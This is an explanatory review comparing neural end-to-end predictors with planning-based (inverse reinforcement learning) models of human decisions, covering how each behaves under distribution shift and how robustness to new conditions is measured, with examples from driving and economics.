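# Learned and planning-based models of human decision-making: how well each predicts people when conditions change

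## What are the two kinds of model, and what does it mean for conditions to change?

A model of human decision-making takes a description of a situation and predicts what a person in it will do. The two main kinds are end-to-end predictors and planning-based models. To build an end-to-end predictor, researchers fit a flexible model, usually a neural network, directly to records of situations and the actions people took in them. To build a planning-based model, they assume that people pursue goals, write down what those goals might be, and compute what someone with those goals would do. Either kind can predict well under the conditions that produced the records. It is harder to know how well it will predict when the road, the task or the people change.

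### A driver approaching a stopped car

A self-driving car may have to predict how a driver in the neighbouring lane will move over the next few seconds as that driver approaches a stopped car. In *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021) built a learned predictor and a planning-based one for real traffic scenes. Both received the map, the driver's general route and the recent movements of every vehicle in view. Each had to output the driver's trajectory, a series of timed positions.

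Their end-to-end predictor was a recurrent neural network, which processes the recent movements one moment at a time and carries a running summary forward. For many recorded snippets of driving, a training algorithm compared the network's output with the trajectory the real driver followed and adjusted the network's weights to shrink the gap. Given the scene with the stopped car, the trained network outputs a slowing trajectory if similar scenes in the recordings usually ended in slowing. It has no built-in component that represents a goal, or a collision as something to avoid.

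The planning-based model starts from a list of things drivers plausibly care about, such as avoiding collisions, making progress and keeping to the lane. Training sets only the weight of each item. The model then searches for the trajectory with the lowest total penalty across these items and predicts that the driver will take it. For example, if holding speed would lead to a crash, the penalty for crashing outweighs the benefit of making progress, so the model predicts that the driver will slow down. Because the driver is also avoiding other moving cars, the model has to predict their trajectories too. Sun and colleagues computed trajectories for the more distant vehicles first and worked inwards to the driver in question.

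The two predictions may be identical here, but they can differ in other conditions. Sun and colleagues point out that a network might learn to predict braking only once the brake lights are on, because the lights and the slowing occur together in the recorded data. A planner can predict braking without the lights, because the obstacle itself makes slowing the best option. But the planner relies on someone's guess about what drivers want to avoid. If drivers mind a frontal collision more than a side one and the planner has a single penalty for all collisions, more data will not add the distinction.

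Every field that builds such models uses some of the vocabulary from this case. The *state* is the situation at one moment. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) simulated a similar driving problem in which each car's state is its position, speed and heading. An *action* is what the person does next, which in that simulation is an acceleration and a rate of turn. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each possible action. A *reward function* scores states and actions by how much the person favours them, and a *cost function* is a reward function with the sign reversed. A *planner* is a procedure that searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, or the lowest total cost, over some future period. People in the same state do different things. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*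 (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) notes that a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, so a predictor needs to output several trajectories with a probability for each.

Both kinds of model can learn from data. An end-to-end predictor learns the whole mapping from situation to action, while a planning-based model that learns from data mostly learns the contents of its cost function. Some planning-based models use a cost function that a modeller wrote by hand. Others estimate it through inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. Inverse planning is the broader term for inferring a person's goals, costs or beliefs by working out which of them would make the person's actions sensible. The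 names for the two approaches vary by field. Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019), in *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, call them "pattern-based" and "planning-based", while Swamy and colleagues use the terms "black-box" and "theory of mind".

### From least to most built-in structure

In practice the choice is a matter of degree. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes model-building as a search through a set of candidate rules. The modeller decides which rules the set contains, then picks the one that fits the data best. Machine learning researchers tend to use very large sets, while economists tend to use small sets of rules that people can interpret. A model's built-in structure is what the modeller fixes about the decision process before looking at the data.

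A model's inductive bias is whatever tips it towards one explanation among several that fit the training data equally well. Every model has some, and behaviour cloning has the least. In behaviour cloning, a modeller trains a policy by supervised learning, which means correcting it towards the recorded human action in each recorded state. As Liang notes, even a simple neural network with enough units can approximate any continuous rule over a bounded range of inputs, so the data almost entirely determine which rule the policy learns. The network's design and the way it trains also have some influence, because they make some rules easier to learn than others.

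Networks with partial structure fall in the middle of the range. Some of the driving systems surveyed in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) use a network to predict where a road user is heading and a search or optimisation step to fill in the trajectory. Economists build hybrids in which machine learning estimates the components of a theory, which are then combined as the theory specifies. In *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) first train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, which contains a set of hypotheses and revises the probability of each as examples arrive. They then train it further on human answers, which pulls it away from the theory, and stop when its predictions on held-out data no longer improve, so how much of the original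 structure remains depends on the data.

One-step utility theories leave less for the data to determine. If someone is choosing between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $120, expected utility theory assigns a subjective value to each prize, multiplies it by the prize's probability and adds up the results for each option. In the simplest version that Liang discusses, the data determine a single number, the person's aversion to risk. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, relaxes these assumptions by letting gains and losses count differently and people misjudge probabilities.

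Full planners have the most structure because they also model how each action leads to a new state, where the person must act again. Prospect theory is structured but does not plan; it only evaluates the options currently available. How well it predicts choices between new gambles is therefore evidence about structure in general, and only indirectly about planning.

This rough ordering ranks models by how much of the decision process the theory specifies, not by how many adjustable parameters they have. For example, a driving planner with ten cost terms has more parameters to tune than the simplest theory of gambles.

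### Four ways for conditions to change

Some situations appear often in the data used to train a model, some rarely and some never, and the responses recorded are those of particular people. Statisticians call this pattern a distribution, and a difference between the pattern in training and the pattern in use is a distribution shift. Four kinds of shift are worth distinguishing when predicting people.

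**Covariate shift** is a change in how often different situations occur, while people's response to any given situation stays the same. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses traffic volume as its example. If roadworks divert extra cars onto a quiet street, drivers may still respond to a two-second gap as they did before, but such gaps, once rare, now make up most of the cases a model must predict.

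**Response shift** is a change in what people do in the same situation. For example, drivers in one town stop for anyone waiting at a zebra crossing, while drivers in the next town carry on. Machine-learning papers usually call this concept shift. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y\|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes its prevalence in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. That explanation also fits human behaviour, so whether a change counts as response shift depends partly on what was measured. Two drivers at the same amber light look identical in the records although one of them is late for work. If the records included lateness, a rise in the number of late drivers would count as covariate shift. Without that column, the same rise looks like a change in how drivers respond to amber.

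**Induced shift** happens when a machine acts on the model's predictions and so creates situations absent from the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that directs drivers leaving a concert to the road it predicts will be fastest. Many of them take it, and the road jams. Swamy and colleagues observe that when a robot plans its movements around a fixed model of people, those movements lead it into states where the model is less accurate.

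**An entirely new kind of task** is a larger change. For example, a model fitted to how shoppers choose between two brands on a shelf might have to predict how they haggle at a market stall. The old data contained no offers or counter-offers, so comparing frequencies before and after the change makes little sense. A behaviour-cloning network with one output per brand cannot make a prediction here. A planner can, once someone has described the available moves and what the shopper wants. A language model can take in the new task as text, and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trains language models on a collection of 160 psychology experiments written as text.

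Some taxonomies, including *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), also list label shift, a change in how often each response occurs overall. This adds little for human behaviour, because the share of drivers who brake can only change if the situations change or if drivers respond to them differently. In practice the kinds of shift occur together. For example, a car that moves to another country encounters both unfamiliar junctions and unfamiliar driving customs.

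### Why a good score on held-out data is weak evidence

Modellers usually test a predictor by splitting their data at random, fitting the model to one part (the training set) and measuring its errors on the other (the test set). This guards well against overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of its training examples that don't recur in other data. But both parts come from the same source, so the test error estimates the error on further data from that source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a good test result as an assurance about performance on the training distribution.

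Very different rules can earn the same score. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which are smaller, are always in one of the other two corners. A network could sort the pictures by shape, by location or by counting white pixels. More pictures from the same source can't show which rule it uses, but a picture of a star in a moon's corner can help. Similarly, if the brake lights were already on in nearly every recorded snippet that ends in slowing, the test set gives almost no indication of whether the network relies on the lights or on the stopped car.

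Preferring simple rules does not guarantee choosing the one that generalises. In an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the training set holds every string of up to four zeros and ones, and only 01 and 0011 count as positive. Listing those two strings can be shorter than stating the general rule behind them, but the list fails on longer strings that the rule should cover. A similar ambiguity arises in planning-based models, because many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

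The test set lacks relevant data in each of the four cases. Under covariate shift, it contains few of the situations that will matter. When the population changes, it has responses only from the original population. When a machine acts on the predictions, it has only responses recorded before the machine did so. When the task is new, it has no examples of that task. In a recent example from Oh and Gobet, language models that performed almost equally well on new participants in familiar experiments differed clearly on new experiments.

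### Who needs predictions that survive a change

Self-driving cars are the most obvious application for these models. The car's software passes predicted trajectories to a planning module, which excludes any path that might end in a collision. No collection of recorded driving covers more than a small part of what happens on public roads, and Wang and colleagues list road geometry, traffic density, driving norms and regulations among the things that vary. Robots in factories and homes face a harder problem in one respect, because every building has its own layout and the tasks keep changing.

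Psychologists want explanations as well as predictions, but they can still use a network that only predicts. It can estimate the noise ceiling, the best accuracy that the randomness in people's answers permits, which indicates how much a theory could improve. Every new experimental design changes the conditions, and Oh and Gobet consider the estimate unvalidated for designs unlike those in the training data.

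Economists often use models to apply what they learn in one setting to another. Liang argues that moderate accuracy in many different domains can be worth more than very high accuracy in just one. Economists disagree about whether their models work across domains in this way. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) reports that some economists believe structured models are more likely to capture regularities that hold widely. It also reports the complaint that economic models, too, fail to generalise.

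The last group of users wants to know what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a helpful robot as playing a game with a human. Both share the human's reward function, but the robot does not know it at the start. The robot will have to act in situations where it has never seen the person choose, so what it infers must hold there too. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who considered the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If they are right, planning-based models should predict people better when conditions change, provided that people choose their actions roughly as the planner does.

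## What does each kind of model assume before it sees any data?

A modeller who uses a planning-based model assumes, before seeing any data, that people choose roughly as a planner does. An end-to-end predictor also rests on assumptions, but they are harder to spot because they are built into the network's design and training procedure and aren't stated as claims about people. Building each model step by step shows where its assumptions enter.

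### From a list of costs to a predicted trajectory

The planning-based predictor that Sun and colleagues built for traffic begins with a list of features, each of which turns a whole trajectory into a number. One adds up, moment by moment, the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit. Others add up squared acceleration, squared jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and squared distance from a short-term goal such as a stop sign. A proximity feature is largest when the car would overlap another one and fades to almost nothing within a few car lengths. The cost of a trajectory is a weighted sum:

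cost = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

This line already limits the prediction to the listed features. It also adds the features up independently, so a hard brake carries the same penalty on an empty road as it does behind a lorry.

The next step turns costs into probabilities. If the model assumed that drivers always take the cheapest trajectory, a single recorded driver who did slightly worse would refute it. Sun and colleagues therefore use the Boltzmann formula, which comes from physics, with cost in the place of energy:

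P(trajectory) = exp(−β × cost) / Z

Someone who behaves this way is Boltzmann-rational: the probability that they choose an option rises exponentially with its value. The number β (beta) sets how reliably they choose better options. When β is 0, every trajectory is equally likely. When β is 1, each one-unit drop in value divides a trajectory's probability by about 2.7, and as β grows, the trajectory with the highest value gets nearly all the probability. Modellers usually fix β in advance, because doubling it and halving every weight gives the same predictions. Levine and Koltun (2012) point out in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* that a person modelled this way acts almost deterministically when the stakes are high and almost at random when the options are similar in value.

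Z, the normalising integral, adds up exp(−β × cost) over every trajectory the driver could have taken, so that the probabilities sum to one. Each prediction is therefore a comparison with all the alternatives, which takes a lot of computation. Levine and Koltun note that the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state. They approximate the distribution by a bell curve around the recorded trajectory, which requires only the slope and curvature of the reward there. The approximation also assumes less about people, because it only needs the driver's trajectory to be better than small variations on it. A driver who takes every bend perfectly on a needlessly long route can still meet that condition.

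In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the exponential form to this field because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even one whose weights are all zero. They looked for a distribution over routes whose average feature totals match those of real drivers. Many distributions meet that condition, so they chose the one with maximum entropy, which favours no route more than the matching requires. The Boltzmann formula follows from that choice, not from studying how people make mistakes.

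The formula's predictions depend on whether a model applies it to whole routes or at each junction in turn. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. A model that applies the formula to whole routes gives each a probability of one third. Some other models apply it at each junction, which gives the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each, and these probabilities change for the return trip.

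Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. For each weight, the training algorithm compares the feature's average value under the model with its average in the data, and it adjusts the weights until these averages agree. For example, if the model's drivers pass closer to other cars than real drivers do, the algorithm raises the proximity weight. To predict, the planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest fitted cost, which is also the most probable one.

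Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by only 22 totals, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and assumed that the weights on these totals do not depend on the destination. That assumption allowed them to pool thousands of different trips, and it justifies using the model to predict trips to addresses that no taxi in the data visited. When the model was given the start and end of a new trip, its most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that picks the fastest route.

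### From recordings to a network

Sun and colleagues train their end-to-end predictor on snippets of the recordings that are 40 time steps long, with the first 10 steps as input and the other 30 as the answer. A recurrent network processes the history of each nearby vehicle, and a pooling step merges the results. For each of the 30 future steps, the network outputs a central estimate and a spread for both coordinates, 120 numbers in all. The loss, or training error, is the negative logarithm of the probability that these numbers assign to the driver's actual positions. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of the network's weights would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The stochastic version repeats this on small random batches of snippets.

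The design still contains assumptions, though none of them refer to goals. Vehicles beyond a set distance have no influence on the prediction. Coordinates are relative to the target car, so the same manoeuvre is represented the same way wherever it happens. Each future position is predicted as a single most likely value with a bell-shaped spread around it, which suits a driver who might go a little faster or slower but not one who might pass a traffic island on either side. These restrictions leave a huge number of possible rules, and the training procedure determines which one the network learns.

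### Braking for an obstacle and braking by habit

Suppose a driver can either brake or continue. The planning model assumes that braking has a reward of −1, and that continuing has a reward of −4 if there is an obstacle ahead and 0 if the road is clear. If β is 1, the probability of braking for an obstacle is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−4)), or 0.95. On a clear road it is 0.27.

Suppose a network has learned to rely on the car's brake light. It starts with a score of −2, adds 5 if the light is on, and converts the resulting score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)).

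| Situation | Planner's probability of braking | Network's probability of braking |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead, light on | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Obstacle ahead, light not yet on | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Clear road, light off | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Clear road, light on | 0.27 | 0.95 |

The error in the second row is the dangerous one, because a warning is most useful just before the driver brakes. Yet this error hardly raises the training loss. If one in a hundred braking snippets begins in that short interval, the network's mistakes there add only about 0.02 to its average loss on braking snippets.

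In the fourth row, the network is right. A lit brake light is strong evidence that a driver is braking, whatever the reason, but this planner does not use it. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for a class of statistical models, in which relying on a correlate can lower the error as long as conditions stay the same. Training therefore rewards a network for using the light.

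The planner can also predict worse than the network. Suppose that nine in ten drivers still brake where a speed camera stood until last year, although the road is clear and none of the planner's cost features describes the spot. A network whose inputs include the car's position on the map can learn this and predict 0.9. The planner predicts 0.27, and more data cannot fix the error. To reach 0.9, it would have to lower the cost of braking from 1 to about −2.2, and it would then predict that nine in ten drivers brake on every clear road.

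### Why networks settle on correlates

To a network, the camera habit and the brake light are both just inputs that correlate with braking. Several rules may fit the recordings equally well, as with the pictures of stars and moons.

Gradient descent tends to learn simple cues first. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small two-layer network. The right answer depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is useful alone. A third input has no bearing on the true rule but usually agrees with the answer. The network learns to use the third input first, and its reliance on it grows exponentially. Once the network gets most examples right by a comfortable margin, they produce little error to learn from, and the true rule stays suppressed. When the third input is almost always right, accuracy approaches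 100% on examples where it agrees with the answer and zero where it doesn't. This happens even with enough data to learn the true rule without the third input present. With a weaker correlation, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, although it keeps the shortcut. "The light is on" is a similarly simple cue, while "the gap to the obstacle is closing too fast" combines several measurements.

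Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) reached a related result by analysing linear networks in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. The networks learn features faster when large clusters of training examples share them, and these features still influence the output more after training has finished. Longer training may therefore not remove the preference for them.

Giving a learned model more inputs can make it worse, because each input is another correlate it could mistake for a cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where an indicator comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both fit the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the indicator is on. When that network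 drives, the indicator stays off until it brakes, so the indicator can't prompt it to start braking. This mistake is usually called causal confusion, or causal misidentification in the paper, and it means treating a correlate of an action, here one of its effects, as its cause.

They tested the idea by adding a record of the previous action to the inputs in several control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the network with the extra information had lower error on held-out demonstrations and then played worse. They also point to an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game:

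| Inputs | Error on held-out demonstrations (perplexity) | Average distance driven | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead view and the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Overhead view only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |

These networks were driving. The problem is less severe for a network that only predicts someone else's car, because its output does not control the brake light. Such a network goes wrong when the mix of moments it must predict changes, for example if a safety system needs a prediction before every brake light comes on. Researchers also disagree about the source of the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work blamed feedback from the model's own actions and denied that causality was involved. Whatever the source, the paper describes the problem as a persistent risk, and says each known case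 has needed either its own fix or costly queries to an expert during training. In one robot-control design it examines, the network can copy part of the correct output directly from its input. This shortcut solves the training problem exactly, and no amount of data removes it.

### Whether scale and pretraining help

Larger networks can represent more rules, but this can make them less accurate on rare groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers to recognise blond hair in photographs where most blond people were women. To counter the correlation, they gave extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group. Wider networks fitted every training image and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error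 rose above 60%. They argue that a large network can rely on gender for the majority and memorise the few exceptions, which takes less memorising than learning hair colour from noisy images. Without the extra weighting, networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

Later work on much bigger models also finds that size by itself changes little. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that their makers had fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had picked up accidental patterns, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model showed these patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

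Pretraining does not remove shortcuts either. For a second task, Sagawa and colleagues built classifiers on a pretrained image network to tell waterbirds from land birds, with the background as the shortcut. On its worst group of test images, the best small classifier had an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best classifier large enough to fit every training image. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that take in both images and text on 124 misleading patterns, and even the best model often made errors because of them. Further training on synthetic examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but lowered their overall performance somewhat.

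In driving, the shortcut is often the car's own motion. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that models can reach competitive scores using only that motion and the navigation command, without any view of the road. It also cites a test in which driving models' accuracy on questions about causes was unrelated to the accuracy of their trajectories, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a model has avoided the shortcut. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a network that processes the scene separately from the car's own motion. This design relied less on the shortcut and performed better in complex scenes, which suggests that a modeller can add a useful inductive bias without adding a planner.

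### How planners go wrong

The speed-camera example shows the simplest failure, a missing feature. Fitting can then distort the weights on the available features to account for the behaviour the missing one would explain, and the planner uses those distorted weights on every other road. A cost function can therefore also rely on a feature that only correlates with the real cause. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which researchers learned reward functions from people's choices between pairs of trajectories. The learned functions relied on the wrong causes even with large numbers of comparisons.

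A constraint can also be wrong. The planner that Sun and colleagues built always follows the route it is given for each car, and some routes in their data were incorrect. In those cases it predicts a trajectory along the wrong road, even when the car's movements clearly point to another, whereas their network can depart from the route. The planner's search also introduces errors. It improves a trajectory through small changes, so it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a very different trajectory would score better. Sun and colleagues saw unnatural movements, which they attributed to either local optima or missing features.

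Even with the right objective, a planning-based model may misrepresent how people plan. Swamy and colleagues built theirs on the strong assumption that a human driver knows the robot car's upcoming plan, sees in all directions and looks five steps ahead. They then simulated drivers who broke these and other assumptions. One had blind spots, another looked only one step ahead, and a third stopped in panic whenever a car came close behind. The model is misspecified for such drivers, meaning that it cannot represent their true decision process. With more data, a misspecified model approaches the best approximation it can represent, which is still wrong. Richer accounts of human error can let a model represent more decision processes, but someone has to think of each error first.

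### How small errors grow over many steps

Some models predict one step at a time and feed each prediction back in as the next situation. Suppose such a model errs with probability ε (epsilon) at each step, as long as it is in situations like those in the recordings. After its first error it may be somewhere the recordings never went, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. Over *T* steps, an error at the first step can spoil all *T*, an error at the second can spoil *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is then at most

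ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1) / 2

which grows in proportion to ε*T*². With an error rate of 1% and 30 steps, the limit is 4.65 wrong steps, against 0.3 if errors did not spread. With 60 steps it is 18.3.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general form of this bound and notes that some problems do produce quadratic growth. In its remedy, DAgger, the trained model acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the model reaches, and the model is retrained on all the data collected so far. The growth becomes linear if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps.

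The argument about compounding errors does not apply to every end-to-end predictor. The network of Sun and colleagues outputs all 30 positions at once, so it does not base later predictions on earlier ones. Compounding matters most when a model simulates people over a long period, or when a machine acts on the predictions and so changes what happens next.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that linear growth is possible without asking an expert anything. Their result requires a logarithmic loss and a policy that uses the same parameters at every step. The expert must also always act the same way in the same state and follow a policy the model can represent. For experts who act partly at random, they showed that quadratic growth can be unavoidable. People are more like these experts, since two drivers in the same recorded state often act differently,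 and people also react to things the recordings leave out. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied simulated walking robots that learned from camera images to copy an expert with full knowledge of the robot's state. Copying became less competitive as they added random noise to the movements, and their theory shows that such randomness can leave an error that copying cannot remove.

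The worst case is even more severe when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that the error can double at every step, which multiplies it about a billion times in 30 steps. If the model commits to 10 actions at a time and fits all of them well, the factor falls to around 1,300. These are worst cases, and errors may grow much less in practice. In robotics tests, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding error played a significant role only with the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations.

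A wrong step also puts a planner in the wrong place. But its cost function is defined even for places that aren't in the recordings, so it can still predict that a driver heading for a wall will steer away.

### When structure should help

De Haan and colleagues give a reason to expect some rules to keep working when conditions change and others to fail. When situations arise in a new way, an action's link to things that merely correlate with it can change, while its link to its true causes stays the same. A model that depends only on the causes therefore remains reliable. A planner's cost function is a guess at what those causes are and how they combine, so it should help to the extent that the guess is right and still holds in the new conditions.

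Roadworks that put obstacles in unusual places don't change how much drivers dislike collisions, so the planner's 0.95 still applies. The network's rule about brake lights is just as late as before, and the delay now matters more often. Drivers also keep braking for the missing camera, so the network keeps its advantage there, but its knowledge of that spot doesn't help in another town.

The planner's predictions are less accurate under response shift. Suppose that drivers in the new town are bolder and assign a penalty of 1.5 instead of 4 to continuing towards an obstacle. They brake 62% of the time, but the planner still predicts 95% because its weights are out of date, although its structure is correct. Recordings from the new town can be used to re-estimate the weights, and there are only a handful of them. If the new drivers instead follow a local custom that none of the planner's features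 describe, the re-estimated weights will be wrong as well.

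## How is robustness to new conditions measured?

A researcher can find out how well a model would predict drivers in a new town by leaving that town's recordings out of training and then testing the model on them. The result depends heavily on which data the researcher leaves out and how they score the errors.

### What to leave out of training

Some hold-out tests are much harder than others. For a model of how people choose between gambles, the order from easiest to hardest is roughly this:

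| Left out of training | Example | Shift that the test probes |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | A tenth of each person's choices | None |
| People | Every choice by some of the participants | Response shift, if these people differ from the rest |
| Stimuli | Every choice that involves certain gambles | Covariate shift |
| A type of task | All card games in which players learn the odds by playing | A new kind of task |
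| A whole domain | An entire study, with its own participants, gambles and procedure | Several shifts at once |

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit a traditional cognitive model to some of a participant's trials and test it on the rest. Nothing changes between training and testing, so the result is a useful baseline for harder tests. Leaving whole participants out of the training data adds little to this test if the researcher picks them at random from the same pool. Testing for response shift requires leaving out a distinct group, such as everyone from one country.

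Busemeyer and Wang (2000) formalised tests on new stimuli in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. Ordinary cross-validation estimates a model's parameters on one sample and tests them on another from the same experimental design. Their method tests them on a new design, such as one with much larger prizes. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008) applied this method across two gambling games. The researchers estimated each participant's parameters from one game and used them to predict that person's choices in the other. Because the same people played both games, differences between people could not explain failed predictions.

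Testing a model on a whole domain left out of its training data is closest to practical use, but if the model fails, the test does not show which change caused the failure. Regrouping the data can help identify the cause. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* uses data from 44 groups of participants, who stated what guaranteed payment they would consider as good as a given lottery. Thirty of the groups come from a single study that presented nearly the same lotteries in 30 countries. Treating each country as a domain mainly tests for response shift, while treating each lottery as a domain, with answers pooled across countries, tests for covariate shift.

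The order in the table is approximate, because the choices of people from another country may be harder to predict than choices about a gamble with slightly different prizes. None of these tests covers induced shift.

### Three measures of transfer

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues define three measures of how well a model fitted in one domain predicts behaviour in another, the target. *Transfer error* is the model's average error on the target sample. *Normalised transfer error*, renamed "transfer shortfall" in the 2025 version of the paper, divides transfer error by the lowest error achievable on that sample. In practice, this is the lowest error that any model in a chosen set reaches when fitted to the target data. *Transfer deterioration* divides transfer error by the error of the same model when refitted on the target.

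The following example compares a structured model, a flexible model and one that always predicts the same number:

| Model | Error when refitted on target | Transfer error | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| Flexible | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Constant | 3.00 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 1.02 |

The constant model has the lowest deterioration because it learned almost nothing that could go out of date, but its predictions are by far the worst. Deterioration is still useful for deciding whether to collect data in the target domain. Refitting on that data halves the flexible model's error and makes it the best of the three, while the structured model gains much less. The structured model is therefore the better choice when there is no target data, and the flexible model is better when there is plenty.

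Normalising divides every model's error on a target by the best achievable error on that target. This doesn't change how the models rank on any single target, but it can change how they rank on an average over several. Suppose the best achievable error is 1 in one town and 10 in another. Model A has errors of 2 and 10, and model B has errors of 1 and 12. A has the lower average error, 6 against 6.5, but B has the lower average normalised error, 1.1 against 1.5, because normalising gives more weight to errors in the first town, where more accurate predictions were possible.

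The normalised measure is also biased against the transferred model. It divides that model's error on new data by the error of a model fitted to those same data, so it will usually exceed 1 even if conditions haven't changed. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest dividing by a cross-validated error from the target domain instead.

### From pairs of domains to a forecast

Because a single pair of domains might be unusually easy or hard, Andrews and colleagues train each model in every domain in turn, test it in all the others and pool the errors. With 44 domains, this gives 44 × 43 = 1,892 training-test pairs. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the pooled errors form a forecast interval for the error in a domain not yet sampled.

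The interval contains 90% of the pooled errors, but its guaranteed coverage of the new error is slightly lower because the pool excludes the new domain. Including it would make 45 × 44 combinations, of which the researcher has seen 44 × 43, or 43 in every 45. The guarantee is 0.9 × 43/45, or 86%. With only 10 domains, it would be 74%. Collecting more answers within each domain makes the fitted models more precise but does not raise the guarantee.

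The guarantee requires the domains to be exchangeable, which means the researcher has no advance reason to expect the new domain to differ from the others in a particular way. The domains can still differ greatly. The assumption fails if there is a time trend, such as drivers becoming more cautious every year, or if sampling is selective, such as experimenters choosing sites where they expect large effects. If the researcher can put a bound on the mismatch, a weaker guarantee is still possible. For example, if each kind of domain is between half and twice as common among future targets as in the collection, a wider interval covers the new error at least 81% of the time.

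The definition of a domain also determines what the interval forecasts. If each domain is a group of participants, the next domain might come from a study already in the collection. Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of their 14 source papers as a domain, so that the forecast was about a new paper, and the guarantee fell to 78%.

Two models' intervals can overlap even if one model nearly always predicts better, because some pairs of domains are harder than others for both models. The ratio of the models' errors on the same pair compares them more directly, and the paper also reports intervals for this ratio.

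### Scoring a prediction

All of these measures need a definition of error. For models that output probabilities, researchers often use the negative log-likelihood, the same loss that Sun and colleagues used to train their network. A choice that the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds −log(0.8), or 0.22, to the total, and one it gave 0.01 adds 4.61, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The planner from the previous section predicted that 95% of drivers would brake for an obstacle, but in the town with bolder drivers only 62% did. Its average score there is 1.17, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving braking and not braking equal probability, although braking is still the most common response. Counting only how often the most likely prediction was right would give the planner 62% and hide its overconfidence.

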